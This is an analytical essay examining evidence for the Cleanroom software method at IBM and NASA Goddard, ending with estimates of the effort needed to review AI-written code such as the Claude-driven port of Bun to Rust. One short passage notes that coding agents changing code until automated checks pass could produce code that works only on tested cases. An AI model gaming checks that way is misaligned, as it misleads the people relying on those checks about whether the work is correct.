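Linger is right that both counts should start at first execution if the question is how well review works. The comparison then depends on how many errors unit testing found in ordinary projects, and there is no public record of that. Linger gives no source for his figure of 30 to 50. A year later, Hausler and his co-authors lowered it to "25 to 35 or more" and cited a book by Dyer, who had helped devise Cleanroom.

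Mills and colleagues had published figures in 1987 that imply an even lower number. They put the industry average at 50 to 60 errors per KLOC and said that ordinary projects found 60 per cent of them before first execution, which leaves 20 to 24. They also claimed that Cleanroom cut the total by as much as half and found more than 90 per cent before first execution, which leaves at most about 2.5 to 3. These figures agree well with the rates that IBM's projects reported, and imply that Cleanroom code had about one-eighth as many errors as ordinary code at first execution.

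However, a ratio taken at first execution compares code that a team has reviewed line by line with code whose programmers haven't yet begun their main effort to remove errors. For someone choosing a method, it is better to compare at the hand-over to independent testers, when the Cleanroom team has finished its review and the ordinary team has finished its unit tests. Cobb and Mills give two to five fixes per KLOC still to come after verification and 10 to 30 after unit testing, so the advantage could be anything from twofold to fifteenfold. Even a twofold advantage would be worth having if the review took no more effort than the tests, but the range is too wide to plan a project on.

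### Comparisons within one project

Industry-wide figures mix different companies, products and staff. Mills and colleagues had one comparison that avoided this, from the early project in which verified code provided about half the function but accounted for a quarter of the errors and less than a tenth of the severe failures. If the two halves were the same size, the debugged half had three times as many errors and more than nine times as many severe failures.

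The threefold difference between the two halves is much smaller than the eight to fifteenfold advantage over the industry. Differences in management and specifications may account for part of the larger gap, and the two halves had the same managers and similar specifications. The programmers of the debugged half may also have removed faults in private before the counting began. Mills and colleagues don't say when it began, so the real difference at first execution may have been greater.

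Whoever chose which half to verify may have picked the easier parts, and the better programmers may have volunteered for the trial. Half the function is also not necessarily half the code. Choosing the method for each component at random would have resolved most of these doubts with almost no effort.

The tape-drive team compared unit testing and verification by applying both to the same module. Writing the test programs, running them and checking the results took one and a half person-weeks and exposed seven errors. The team's verification took an hour and a half and found the same seven errors plus three more.

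This is the most direct evidence in IBM's reports that verification can replace unit tests, since the tests found nothing that the reviewers missed. But it comes from only one module, which the team chose. Hausler and his co-authors don't say which check came first or whether the reviewers knew what the tests had found, which would have made the errors easier to find. The hour and a half also doesn't include the time spent writing the intended functions, which the reviewers needed to verify the code.

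### Two accounts of COBOL/SF

COBOL/SF was IBM's first commercial Cleanroom product and the project that Cleanroom's advocates wrote about most. Mills and colleagues said in 1987 that the team had verified every control structure in the design text in a "formal, mathematics-based group inspection". If their account is accurate, the project's results are evidence for functional verification.

NASA's researchers gave a different description three years later. Green and colleagues wrote that the developers aimed for simple designs and small procedures, "with walkthroughs used as a substitute for verification". In a walkthrough, an author leads colleagues through a design while they look for problems, but they need not answer a fixed question for every sequence, choice and loop.

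The accounts may describe the same meetings. Green and colleagues add that the emphasis was on proving the design correct, which sounds like more than a casual reading. The practice could also have changed, since the 1987 article describes a first phase of 20,000 lines and NASA's report describes a product of 80,000. Green and colleagues hadn't worked on COBOL/SF and relied on IBM's papers and advice from IBM staff. Linger had managed the project, so he knew far more about it, but he also had more reason to present it as rigorous.

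COBOL/SF is good evidence for simple design and careful group review, and weaker evidence that the project's results came from answering all the correctness conditions. The review records would show whether they did, but IBM's articles don't reproduce any.

### Selection, skill and interest

Nearly everyone who reported these results had a stake in them. Linger ran IBM's Cleanroom centre, Cobb and Mills worked for a company that sold Cleanroom training, and Hausler was one of the principal developers of COBOL/SF. This doesn't make their numbers false. Developers and testers are usually the only people who can count a project's errors, and Linger published the unfavourable 5.1 as well as the zeros. The list had grown to 17 entries by 1994 and included a University of Tennessee tool at 6.1.

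The choice of projects is a more serious problem. Cobb and Mills call their table "Selected sample of Cleanroom projects" and say that all the others they know of also report substantial improvements. Linger doesn't explain how he chose his. A team that gave up on Cleanroom halfway, or went back to unit testing, would have had no final error rate to send him. No second team built any of the products in the list by ordinary methods for comparison.

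The averages also depend heavily on a few large entries. Between 1993 and 1994, the reported average fell from 3.3 to 2.3 errors per KLOC, mostly because of the addition of a 350,000-line operating system for Ericsson's telephone switches, which had about one error per KLOC. Without it, the 1994 average would have been about 3. Ericsson's project was still unfinished when the article appeared, so its testers may have had more errors to find.

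At least five of the IBM entries in Linger's list cover only a first increment. The AOEXPERT/MVS record suggests how much this can matter:

| Stage of AOEXPERT/MVS | KLOC | Errors found | Errors per KLOC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First increment | 16 | 43 | 2.7 |
| Second increment | 50 | 41 | 0.8 |
| Third increment | 41 | 97 | 2.4 |
| System, performance and field tests | 107 | 93 | 0.9 |
| All testing | 107 | 274 | 2.6 |

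A third of the errors appeared only in tests of the whole system. Counting only those found in tests of separate increments would have given a rate of 1.7 instead of 2.6. The first increment's rate happened to be close to the final rate, but a team that stopped counting after the second increment would have reported less than half the final rate. First-increment rates are therefore poor predictors of the rate for a finished product, and could be too high or too low.

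Green and colleagues say that IBM hired the COBOL/SF developers directly from college, so long experience can't explain their success. But they may still have been unusually good programmers. Hausler had graduated summa cum laude in 1983. He and his colleagues also worked in a team of about six under Linger, who had helped to invent the method.

AOEXPERT/MVS is a better test of Cleanroom with ordinary staff. Its 50 people ranged from newly retrained programmers to veterans of 25 years. Only one manager and two developers had used Cleanroom before, and few of the team knew the operating system they were writing for. Many early designs specified normal operation but omitted errors and unexpected input.

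The managers arranged a demonstration for which a senior programmer prepared a design. His team of five reviewed it for three hours while about 45 colleagues followed on paper copies. The design failed, which surprised most of the audience, and the number of changes it needed surprised them even more. For the rest of the first increment, an experienced Cleanroom user attended every review.

The test team had predicted five errors per KLOC, based on earlier Cleanroom projects, but found 2.6. Some testers were upset to find so few errors in the first increment, which makes it less likely that they had stopped looking. The group was too large and mixed to be an elite, although it did get more expert coaching than most companies could have supplied.

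### What happened after delivery

Field use is the strongest part of IBM's case because its results don't depend on how errors were counted during testing. An aerospace company used COBOL/SF intensively for six months and never found a restructured program that behaved differently from the original. Customers reported seven minor errors in the first three years, about 0.1 per KLOC. At Mills's figure of one to five failures per KLOC at release, a product of 85,000 lines would have had 85 to 425 failures. Maintenance and customer support together took less than one person-year per year.

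The number of errors customers report depends on how many customers there are, and Linger gives no sales figures. But COBOL/SF was easy to check, because a customer could run the old program and the restructured one on the same data and compare the results. Months without a complaint are therefore stronger evidence of correctness than they would be for most software.

Linger also mentions a device controller that had no errors in two years at more than 300 customer sites. If all the sites used it throughout, that is about 600 site-years. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate was probably below one failure per 200 site-years, if customers noticed and reported every failure. AOEXPERT/MVS had no operational errors at three test sites and none reported after release, but Hausler and his co-authors don't say how many customers had bought it.

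Cobb and Mills cite even better records. IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter contained 63,000 lines of software, and they say that millions of users had reported no software failure in more than six years. Some users may have had failures that they cleared by restarting the typewriter and never reported. Cobb and Mills also say that the space shuttle's 500,000 lines of software had no defect in any flight.

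Their table lists functional verification and inspections as the methods behind these two successes, and uses the name Cleanroom only for later projects. So the most impressive field records are evidence for careful specification and review, which a team can combine with unit tests, but they don't show that forbidding programmers to run their code improves it. Even the credit for the shuttle is open to dispute. Johnnie Henderson, who coordinated quality for its onboard software, attributed three releases without product defects to her organisation's analysis of past defects and the process improvements that followed.

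### Why the method stayed rare

In *A Recent Cleanroom Success Story* (1992), an early report on AOEXPERT/MVS, Hausler wrote that IBM had "broadly embraced" Cleanroom, but the published reports show more limited use. The 1994 list has a dozen IBM entries, several of them small or unfinished, although the company had put more than 10,000 students through its courses on program design. There may have been other projects that nobody wrote up. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many companies used the method, so the evidence that it was rare comes mainly from its advocates' own remarks and from how few new projects were reported later.

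In her essay in the Software Technology Support Center's pamphlet, Henderson asks why such a promising method hadn't "spread like wildfire". She gives three reasons: people thought Cleanroom too mathematical for real work, they disliked the ban on unit testing, and most software organisations were too undisciplined to follow any defined process. She thinks the first two objections are mostly mistaken, but her evidence comes largely from Mills, Dyer and Linger, and she reports no interviews with managers who had rejected the method.

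Some of her evidence also supports the doubters. To show that random tests cover enough of a program, she cites a study by Dyer in which such tests covered all the high-level requirements and about 80 per cent of requirements overall. Managers might well have wanted some unit tests for the remaining 20 per cent or so.

A US Army project described in the same pamphlet weakens the argument about discipline. Engineers at Picatinny Arsenal rebuilt an existing system in an organisation that the project's report calls immature, and more than tripled their output, from 121 to 443 lines per person-month. Training and coaching took 16 person-months, compared with 86 for development. This suggests that an ordinary organisation could learn Cleanroom if someone paid for the training, as a Defense Department programme did there.

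The error rates reported for Picatinny make the improvement look larger and longer-lasting than it was. Sherer, Arnold and Kouchakdjian give 2.82, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.16 failures per KLOC for the four increments, but they divided the failures found at each stage by all the code written so far. That choice has some justification, because the testers reran the old code along with the new. Dividing by the new code alone gives 2.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Most of the early failures came from specifications that nobody had updated after design changes, and once the team fixed that problem the rate stopped falling. Failures caused by coding errors rose from two in the first increment to six in the fourth.

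Henderson hoped that Cleanroom just needed more time. She cites the management writer Peter Senge, who estimated that basic innovations typically take 30 years to incubate. More than 40 years have passed since the first IBM reports. Inspections and structured programming did become ordinary practice, as Beizer pointed out, so companies were willing to adopt parts of what Cleanroom teams did.

The way people counted errors may have slowed adoption. A manager whose records began at function testing would have seen about five errors per KLOC in the company's own projects and 3.3 in Linger's. To believe in a tenfold improvement, the manager had to accept an estimate of how many faults the company's programmers had removed in private. A manager could turn Cleanroom down without doubting IBM's figures, because its drawbacks were much easier to see than the improvement. It required weeks of training,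 a long specification phase with no running code to show for it, and programmers who gave up testing their own work.

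## NASA Goddard's Cleanroom projects

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center also used Cleanroom on working systems. In 1976 Goddard, the University of Maryland and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation had set up the Software Engineering Laboratory to find out which development methods worked. When Goddard's first Cleanroom project began in 1988, the laboratory had years of records on similar software, most of it for controlling and tracking satellites from the ground. Goddard could therefore judge its results better than IBM's advocates, who had to compare their projects with rough industry averages.

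The laboratory wanted to see Cleanroom tried by people who hadn't invented it. It wasn't fully independent, since IBM's Dyer and Baker helped train the team, and Basili, who co-wrote the report on the project, had co-founded the laboratory. But it rejected methods that failed. According to NASA's *Proceedings of the Eighteenth Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1993), it had tried paying an extra, independent team to check requirements and test the software. Costs rose by 30 to 60 per cent, reliability didn't improve, and Goddard's flight software division decided against the practice.

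### The first project

The first Cleanroom project was the satellite-pointing program whose two code readers had so few findings in common. It was part of the ground system for the Upper Atmosphere Research Satellite. Work ran from January 1988 to January 1990. Green and colleagues put the finished size at about 34 KSLOC, mostly FORTRAN, including 2.9 KSLOC of graphic displays built without Cleanroom.

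Four developers started the project, and one left NASA during the design. Two people tested the system, and a third helped for a while. All of them also worked on other projects that used Goddard's ordinary method, so they sometimes had to switch methods during the day. None had worked on this kind of subsystem before. After a one-week course, two were sceptical about going ahead, two were cautiously confident and two were confident.

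The developers wrote their code on personal computers and had no access to the mainframe it was meant for. They passed it on floppy disks to the testers, who compiled and ran it. This made the ban on running code easy to enforce, though the ban was somewhat flexible. Developers tracing a failure could ask the testers for extra runs, and once someone had to build a modified version of the system to isolate the cause.

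Before coding, the developers wrote detailed designs in structured English and gave them to one another to study. They then met to discuss the faults they had found. Every design went through at least two such reviews.

### Where the team found its faults

Green and colleagues counted the faults found at each stage:

| Activity | Faults found | Share | Most common types |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Design reviews | 542 (projected) | 32% | Data declaration 45%, interface 24%, control flow 20% |
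| Code reading | 883 | 53% | Data use 32%, data declaration 19%, interface 17% |
| Compilation | 74 | 4.5% | FORTRAN syntax 100% |
| Testing | 175 | 10.5% | Interface 34%, data use 23%, control flow 12%, data initialization 12% |
| Total | 1,674 | 100% | |

Green and colleagues estimated the figure for design reviews by finding 18.4 faults per KSLOC in a representative sample of the designs and scaling this up to the whole system. They treat the counts for designs and for code reading as minimums, because the developers also corrected faults of their own that nobody recorded.

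The team removed nearly 90 per cent of these faults before running the first test case, close to the 90 per cent or more that Mills and colleagues claimed for Cleanroom. The percentage covers only known faults, so any found later would lower it. It also doesn't show that Cleanroom did better than Goddard's ordinary method, because other Goddard teams read designs and code too, and the laboratory didn't normally track the faults they found in designs.

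Of the 101 subroutines, 62 per cent compiled at the first attempt, and all but one of the rest compiled at the second. This suggests that the developers were careful, but it does not show that their logic was correct.

### 3.3 errors per KSLOC, or 4.5, or 5.6

In testing, the project had 3.3 errors per thousand source lines of code, compared with about 6 on a typical Goddard project. Green and colleagues call the 3.3 figure "artificially high" for this comparison because Goddard's usual count left out errors programmers found in unit testing.

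They are right if the aim is to compare the code at first execution. But the hand-over to independent testers matters more to someone choosing a method. At that point, 3.3 against 6 is roughly the right comparison, and it favours Cleanroom without adjustment.

These figures count each corrective change as one error. Testing found 175 faults, which is 5.1 per KSLOC when divided by 34 KSLOC, or 5.6 when divided by the 31 KSLOC that the Cleanroom team wrote. Comparing 5.6 with the usual 6 is not a fair test of Cleanroom's effect, because the 6 counts corrections rather than faults. At 3.3 corrections per KSLOC, the team made between 100 and 115, each covering about 1.6 faults on average. If corrections on ordinary projects covered as many, those projects had nearly 10 faults per KSLOC.

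Linger later listed the project at 4.5 errors per KLOC, whereas Green and colleagues reported 3.3. He doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that his figure includes acceptance testing, the last check of a finished system against its requirements. Green and colleagues' figures stop before that stage, which began in March 1990, the month of their report. They planned to adjust the figures after acceptance testing, and about 40 more corrections would have raised the rate to 4.5. If that is what happened, 4.5 can be fairly compared with the usual 6 only if the 6 also includes acceptance testing, which Green and colleagues don't make clear.

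Goddard's usual error rate is also uncertain. At NASA's 1993 workshop, Frank McGarry of Goddard gave an average of about 4.5 errors per KSLOC for eight similar systems from 1985 to 1989. Green and colleagues' figure of 3.3 is about a quarter below that average, while Linger's 4.5 is no improvement. The eight systems ranged from 1.7 to 8.9, so neither figure would have been unusual for an ordinary project. McGarry and Green may also have counted errors from different stages of testing, and nobody can tell from one project how much of the difference was luck.

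The Cleanroom subsystem was meant to be about 12 per cent of a larger ground system, and other Goddard developers were building the rest at the same time by the ordinary method. The rest would have been a better comparison because, although its subsystems did different jobs, they were for the same satellite and had the same shifting specifications. Green and colleagues don't report an error rate for those subsystems.

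### Lines per hour

The Cleanroom team produced 4.9 lines of code per staff hour, compared with 2.9 on a typical project. The hours run from requirements analysis through system testing, so they include the time spent reading code.

Wordy code raises the number of lines written per hour, just as it lowers an error rate. Goddard had expected this subsystem to take 22,000 lines, and it took 34,000. However, Goddard's systems usually grew by about 40 per cent as their requirements became clearer. If the subsystem had grown by only that much in the same number of hours, the rate would still have been about 4.4 lines an hour, so wordiness can't explain much of the gain.

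### How much of Cleanroom the team used

The Goddard team read its code line by line instead of doing functional verification. The IBM method called for reading by stepwise abstraction, in which the reader works out what each small piece of code computes, combines the pieces into larger ones, and compares the result with the specification. Basili gave the developers a session on this technique, but they kept to Goddard's usual practice and checked the lines against the detailed design.

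The Goddard team's design reviews were also less formal than IBM's. IBM based its reviews on the inspections devised by its engineer Michael Fagan, which follow a set procedure, while the Goddard team held the kind of informal peer review it already knew. The team also tried to design the system as state machines, which combine stored data with the operations on it, much as a state box does. The developers found the idea helpful, but the code showed few signs of it. Green and colleagues suggest that the specifications, which described the system function by function, led them to a different structure.

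For statistical testing, the testers built a profile of expected use by watching operators use similar systems. But the program took few inputs and ran through its steps in a fixed order, so the test cases drawn from the profile were nearly all alike, and the testers abandoned many of them.

The testers also needed test data earlier than usual because the builds were small, and the separate system that was supposed to simulate the data wasn't ready. Sometimes they had to alter a test to avoid a part of the program that didn't work yet, and they put off checking many functions until the last build. They added tests of critical functions that the usage profile missed, and kept testing until they had checked every required function on their list. This was sensible, but it was closer to ordinary functional testing than to a random sample of use. Green and colleagues give no mean time to failure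 for the finished system.

Some of the drop from 6 to 3.3 could reflect weaker testing if the tests, which were nearly all alike, exercised less of the program than Goddard's usual tests did. The testers' checklist makes this less likely, but only a comparison after acceptance testing could show whether this happened.

The first project's good results can't be credited to the correctness conditions or to statistical sampling. The team did use separate testers, follow the ban on running code, and do a great deal of reading.

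### What might have produced the improvement

The team spent a larger share of its effort on design and code reading than other teams did. *Software Process Improvement in the NASA Software Engineering Laboratory* (McGarry, Pajerski and colleagues, 1994) reports that design took 23 per cent of the effort on ordinary projects and 33 per cent under Cleanroom. Coding fell from 21 to 18 per cent of the effort, but reading rose from 15 to 52 per cent of coding time, which raised it from about 3 to about 9 per cent of all effort.

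Independent evidence also supports code reading. McGarry and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation looked for faults in three FORTRAN programs. Each programmer used a different technique on each program: reading the code, testing it against its specification, and writing tests to run particular statements. Reading found the most faults, both in total and per hour, although the programmers were most familiar with testing against a specification. An earlier trial with 42 students also gave positive results.

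The programs in that experiment had only 48 to 144 executable statements, and according to Basili's *Learning Through Application*, the readers used stepwise abstraction. The Cleanroom team read a much larger system with a different technique. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that tripling the reading would have helped, whatever else the team did.

The ban on running code may have worked by making developers read code carefully. Green and colleagues say the developers wrote more detailed designs because they realised the designs had to be good if they couldn't test the code. At the 1993 workshop, Basili said that code reading is more effective when no testing follows it. If that is how the ban worked, a manager might get the same benefit by insisting on careful reading before any unit tests, but no Goddard project compared the two approaches.

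The ban could also slow developers down. A programmer who is unsure what a system routine does can usually find out by running it. Green and colleagues warn that without the mainframe, developers might spend longer searching the documentation or asking coworkers than they would have spent experimenting.

Several other things also changed. The team received its code in six builds of about 5 KSLOC each, whereas similar Goddard systems had one build for every 60 to 80 KSLOC. Testers would have had much less code to search when a build failed. The developers followed strict common standards for design and coding, which made it easier to read each other's work. Green and colleagues thought that applying the standards consistently mattered more than their content. The team also spent 30 per cent of its design effort studying the requirements and getting ambiguities resolved before it designed anything.

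An observer from the University of Maryland, who knew IBM's version of the method, spent 10 to 15 hours a week at Goddard answering questions, adapting the process, checking that people followed it, and giving them feedback as they worked. Over the full two years, if the observer stayed that long, this would come to between 1,000 and 1,500 hours. The project took about 7,000 staff hours at 4.9 lines an hour, so the observer's time would have been a large addition for such a small team. Counting it would reduce productivity to a little over 4 lines an hour, still well above the usual 2.9. The effect on quality is harder to judge, and few ordinary teams have an expert at hand to notice when they start skipping steps.

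Any of these changes could have reduced errors, and a team could adopt most of them while still running its own code. The project introduced them all together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

### The larger project

NASA's *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1990) shows that the laboratory was pleased with Cleanroom at first. Basili reported higher productivity and fewer errors, and said that Cleanroom had coped well with changing requirements. His main reservation was that the team had needed better training. McGarry listed Cleanroom among the technologies that had worked. At the time, the laboratory had results from only one project of its own.

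Two more Cleanroom projects followed, starting about 26 months after the first team's training. Goddard's own staff built a system of about 20,000 lines for SAMPEX, a small science satellite, and a contractor built one of about 150,000 lines for the Wind and Polar spacecraft. McGarry and colleagues call the smaller project "very successful" and the larger one "not so successful". They couldn't tell whether Cleanroom had failed to scale up or the contractor's team had lacked training and motivation.

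Linger gives a single rate of 4.2 errors per KLOC for the two projects combined, which doesn't show how they differed. But the larger project has nearly nine-tenths of the lines, so its own rate must be close to the combined one. It would be about 4.8 per KLOC if the smaller project had no errors, and 4.0 if the smaller project had 6 per KLOC. So on Linger's figures the larger project was roughly level with the average of 4.5 that McGarry gave for systems in the late 1980s, before any adjustment for errors that ordinary teams found in unit testing.

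The disappointing result doesn't prove that the reasoning behind Cleanroom breaks down in large systems, because the two follow-on projects differed in who built them as well as in size. The contractor's team may have been less willing to use a method that someone else had chosen. But size could well have mattered. The three developers on the first project felt they understood the entire system better than they usually would. Nobody on a project of 150,000 lines could read everything, so each reader would have to trust descriptions of code written by people they might hardly know.

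The productivity gain didn't last either. Looking back over all three projects, McGarry and colleagues say that defect rates improved but productivity "remained about the same" as the laboratory's baseline.

### Cleanroom against other ways of testing

In 1993 Rose Pajerski and Donald Smith of Goddard compared the laboratory's testing approaches and found that the four Cleanroom projects, the fourth of which seems to have been unfinished, had a higher average error rate than the other projects. They called the result "somewhat misleading" because Cleanroom's statistics include kinds of error that the other projects' statistics leave out. They also cited a 1991 paper by Green and Pajerski in which some classes of Cleanroom project had done better than the baseline.

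This warning is fair, but it can't fully explain why the Cleanroom average ended up above the others. The first project's count had the same disadvantage and was still well below the usual rate, so the later Cleanroom projects must have done worse or the ordinary ones improved.

The ordinary projects had improved. McGarry reported that the laboratory's average error rate fell from about 4.5 errors per KSLOC in the late 1980s to about 1 in 1990–93. Over the same period, the share of code that teams reused from earlier systems rose from about 20 to 79 per cent. Reused code has already been tested and used, and Pajerski and Smith found much lower error rates on projects with a lot of it. Basili later pointed out that the laboratory had no control group for its overall improvement, which might have happened anyway.

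The lowest error rates in the comparison of testing approaches came from three recent projects with an independent test team. Like Cleanroom, these projects separated development from testing, but their developers also ran their own unit and integration tests, which is close to what Beizer wanted. The comparison does not establish that unit testing made the difference, because the developers' own tests would have removed errors before the counting began, and the projects may have reused more code. Pajerski and Smith said only that the approach showed promise and deserved further study.

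Errors in use would have been a better test, but the laboratory's published assessments don't give them separately for Cleanroom systems. Pajerski and Smith's early figures suggest that an improvement would have been hard to detect. Goddard's software for single satellite missions, most of it developed by ordinary methods, had about 0.1 errors per KSLOC in five years of operation. COBOL/SF, the IBM product with the celebrated field record, had about the same rate in three years. (The satellite software ran only one to five times a day, so its errors had fewer chances to appear.)

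### What the laboratory recommended

The laboratory eventually recommended parts of Cleanroom for smaller projects. In *Software process evolution at the SEL* (1994), Basili and Green concluded that Goddard could use the method's key elements successfully, especially for systems of fewer than 50,000 lines. They had not seen similar gains in reliability or cost on larger systems and were still investigating. In December 1994, McGarry and colleagues wrote that a fourth project was under way and that the laboratory would evaluate it before declaring the method "operational".

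After the first project, Green and colleagues had already suggested better training in reading, agreement on standards before work began, and more communication between developers and testers. The two teams had stopped communicating after they analysed the requirements, and the testers later found that the program didn't produce the diagnostic output they needed to check its results.

Basili's group continued to study how people read. By 1993 it had developed techniques that gave each reader of a requirements document a particular class of defect to look for, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. Basili reported that readers using these techniques did significantly better than those who used a checklist or read however they liked.

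## How much AI-written code a Cleanroom team could review

NASA's largest Cleanroom project had 150,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to read in full. A group of AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, can now write that much in about two hours. A team using Cleanroom on such code would have to decide how much of it people could check.

### Who would do what

Cleanroom's division of work carries over fairly well to AI-written code. People would still write the function specification and the model of expected use, because only they know what they want. An AI system would write the code, with an intended function beside each control structure. A review team would check the correctness conditions, and separate testers would then run the code for the first time.

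Reviewers would need to take the most care with the intended functions. If an AI system misreads a request and writes code that matches its own mistaken intended function, the answer to every correctness question is still yes. Reviewers should therefore check each intended function against the level above before they look at the code, and people should probably write the top levels themselves.

A second AI system could check several hundred correctness conditions without tiring, but a copy of the model that wrote the code would probably make many of the same mistakes. Machine-checked proof is more independent, although *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of AI-written security software in which the proofs missed several critical defects.

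Rewriting code that was hard to verify took people a long time, so a team with a deadline had good reason to accept awkward code. An AI system can produce another version in minutes, but the team still has to verify each one. A team that keeps asking for rewrites may eventually accept a misleading argument that the code is correct.

The ban on running code fits AI authors less well, because coding agents usually work by running code, reading the error messages and trying again. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes automatic checks that the company's agents use to confirm they are on the right track. The agents can't see what the checks do, which makes it harder to write code that works only on the tested cases. But an agent that changes its code until a check passes is still doing what Mills disliked about debugging. Programmers may take more care when someone else will run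 their code first, but nobody seems to have shown that AI systems do.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun from the language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory faults that had been crashing Bun. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

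Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in the port looking good. But people use the port. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once on Bun's Rust rewrite. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two more looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At their fastest, they wrote 1,300 lines a minute. The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

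Claude wrote this draft without compiling it. Sumner had forbidden the compiler because it was slow, not to follow Cleanroom practice. The compiler later reported about 16,000 errors, or 30 for every thousand lines of the original. Goddard's first Cleanroom team had 2.4 compilation faults per thousand lines. The comparison is unfair to Claude, since one mistake can cause many error messages and Rust's compiler is much stricter than a FORTRAN compiler. Still, this case does not suggest that forbidding an AI system to run its code makes it careful.

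Sumner relied on tests to decide when the port was finished, and merged it once every test passed on all six platforms. Bun's existing test suite could run unchanged on the Rust version and had more than a million assertions, each checking one result. Sumner also checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences from the original, and read "a lot of the code" himself. By July he knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one.

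### How long a full review would take

Nobody did a Cleanroom review of Bun, so the effort in the table is an estimate based on the size of the Zig version and the rates reported for earlier projects.

| Basis of the estimate | What the hours cover | Staff hours |
|---|---|---:|
| NASA's first Cleanroom project, 4.9 lines per staff hour | All work from requirements to system testing | 109,000 |
| Code reading at 9 per cent of that effort, as at Goddard | Two people reading code line by line | 10,000 |
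| Stavely's 478-line program, about eight staff hours | Two people verifying code together | 9,000 |
| Linger's "few seconds" per condition | Four people answering the conditions | 2,400 |

The lowest figure comes from this calculation:

535,496 lines × 0.4 conditions × 10 seconds × 4 reviewers ≈ 2,400 hours

All three multipliers are assumptions. The 0.4 conditions per line is roughly the density in Linger's queue procedure, which has 15 conditions in just under 40 printed lines. That density would be higher if the line count excluded comments, as the count for Bun does. Ten seconds is a generous reading of "a few seconds", and four people make a small team.

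Most of the 45-fold gap between the highest and lowest figures exists because they count different work. NASA's developers had to study requirements, design the system, write it and help correct it, and an AI system would now do much of that. The 2,400 hours cover only answering questions about code that already has a simple design and a good intended function for every structure.

The lowest figure also assumes that a team can review 900 lines an hour. The two people who reviewed Stavely's program covered about 120 lines an hour, and that program was small and written to be verified. A total of roughly 9,000 to 10,000 hours is therefore more believable, or about twice that with four reviewers instead of two.

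Even these figures leave out some of the work. If the draft had 30 faults per thousand lines, as Goddard's readers found in their own code, the reviewers would find about 16,000. Discussing each for five minutes would take a team of four another 5,400 staff hours. The reviewers would also have to read the specification. On COBOL/SF, specification text was four times as long as the design, which for Bun would mean about two million lines. The Rust version had also grown to about 780,000 lines by July, which would raise the estimates by nearly half.

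Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code could have done the port by hand in about a year, or roughly 5,400 hours of work in total. At Stavely's pace, reviewing the AI's version would have taken longer than that. Sumner's estimate is a guess, but it suggests that a full human review could cancel out the time saved by using AI.

Keeping up with the port would have been harder still. At 900 lines an hour, one team's review would take almost 600 hours of meetings. Nine teams, or 36 people, could finish in 11 days by meeting six hours a day. At Stavely's pace, the same schedule would require nearly 70 pairs.

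A careful review might have caught some of the 19 regressions, which the AI reviewers and the tests had missed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a call that added a file to a list was inside an assertion. Zig always runs such a call, but Rust removes this kind of assertion, along with any call inside it, from the version that users receive. The file was never added to the list, and part of Bun's development server broke. Someone comparing the two versions would see matching lines, but a Cleanroom reviewer would have to ask what the Rust line computes, and could notice the difference if they knew Rust well.

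### Review at one company

Reviewers can also fall behind on everyday work, which is far more common than porting half a million lines in 11 days. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. His measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for approval. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, with developers whose use hadn't changed as a control.

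Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
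|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. A silent approval, like silence in a Cleanroom meeting, doesn't show that anyone checked the code. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

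The average developer changed about 12,500 lines a month by April 2026, up from 5,200. Verifying that much at Stavely's pace would take about 210 staff hours, which is more than one person's working month. Even at Linger's pace, it would take a team of four about 56 staff hours. So a company like this would need at least one full-time reviewer for every three developers, and perhaps more reviewers than developers. (Some of the changed lines were deletions or routine edits, which are quicker to check.)

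The drop in human review didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, some of which could take years to appear. The evidence also comes from one company, and developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. In the other research they survey, one controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder for later developers to maintain, while other studies found growing complexity and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder).

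### Ways to review less

A team could verify only the code where a fault would do the most harm. Some of that code is easy to find in Rust, because programmers must mark as "unsafe" any code whose memory use the compiler can't fully check. Bun has about 27,000 lines of unsafe code, which a pair could verify in about 450 staff hours at Stavely's pace. Stavely and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go in without a human review.

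This leaves the rest of the program to tests and AI reviewers. The missing call in Bun's development server wasn't a memory fault, so a team that read only the unsafe code would probably have overlooked it. The critical code may also depend on results from code that nobody has read. The team must then verify that code or add checks that reject bad values.

**Simpler designs.** The team could also agree to review only designs with few conditions. Shrinking Bun to a fifth of its size, the reduction claimed for the COBOL/SF prototype, would cut the 9,000 hours to 1,800. Bun is unlikely to shrink that much, because it has to reproduce the behaviour of many existing tools and Sumner kept the old structure so that his team could still maintain it. New software has more room for simplification.

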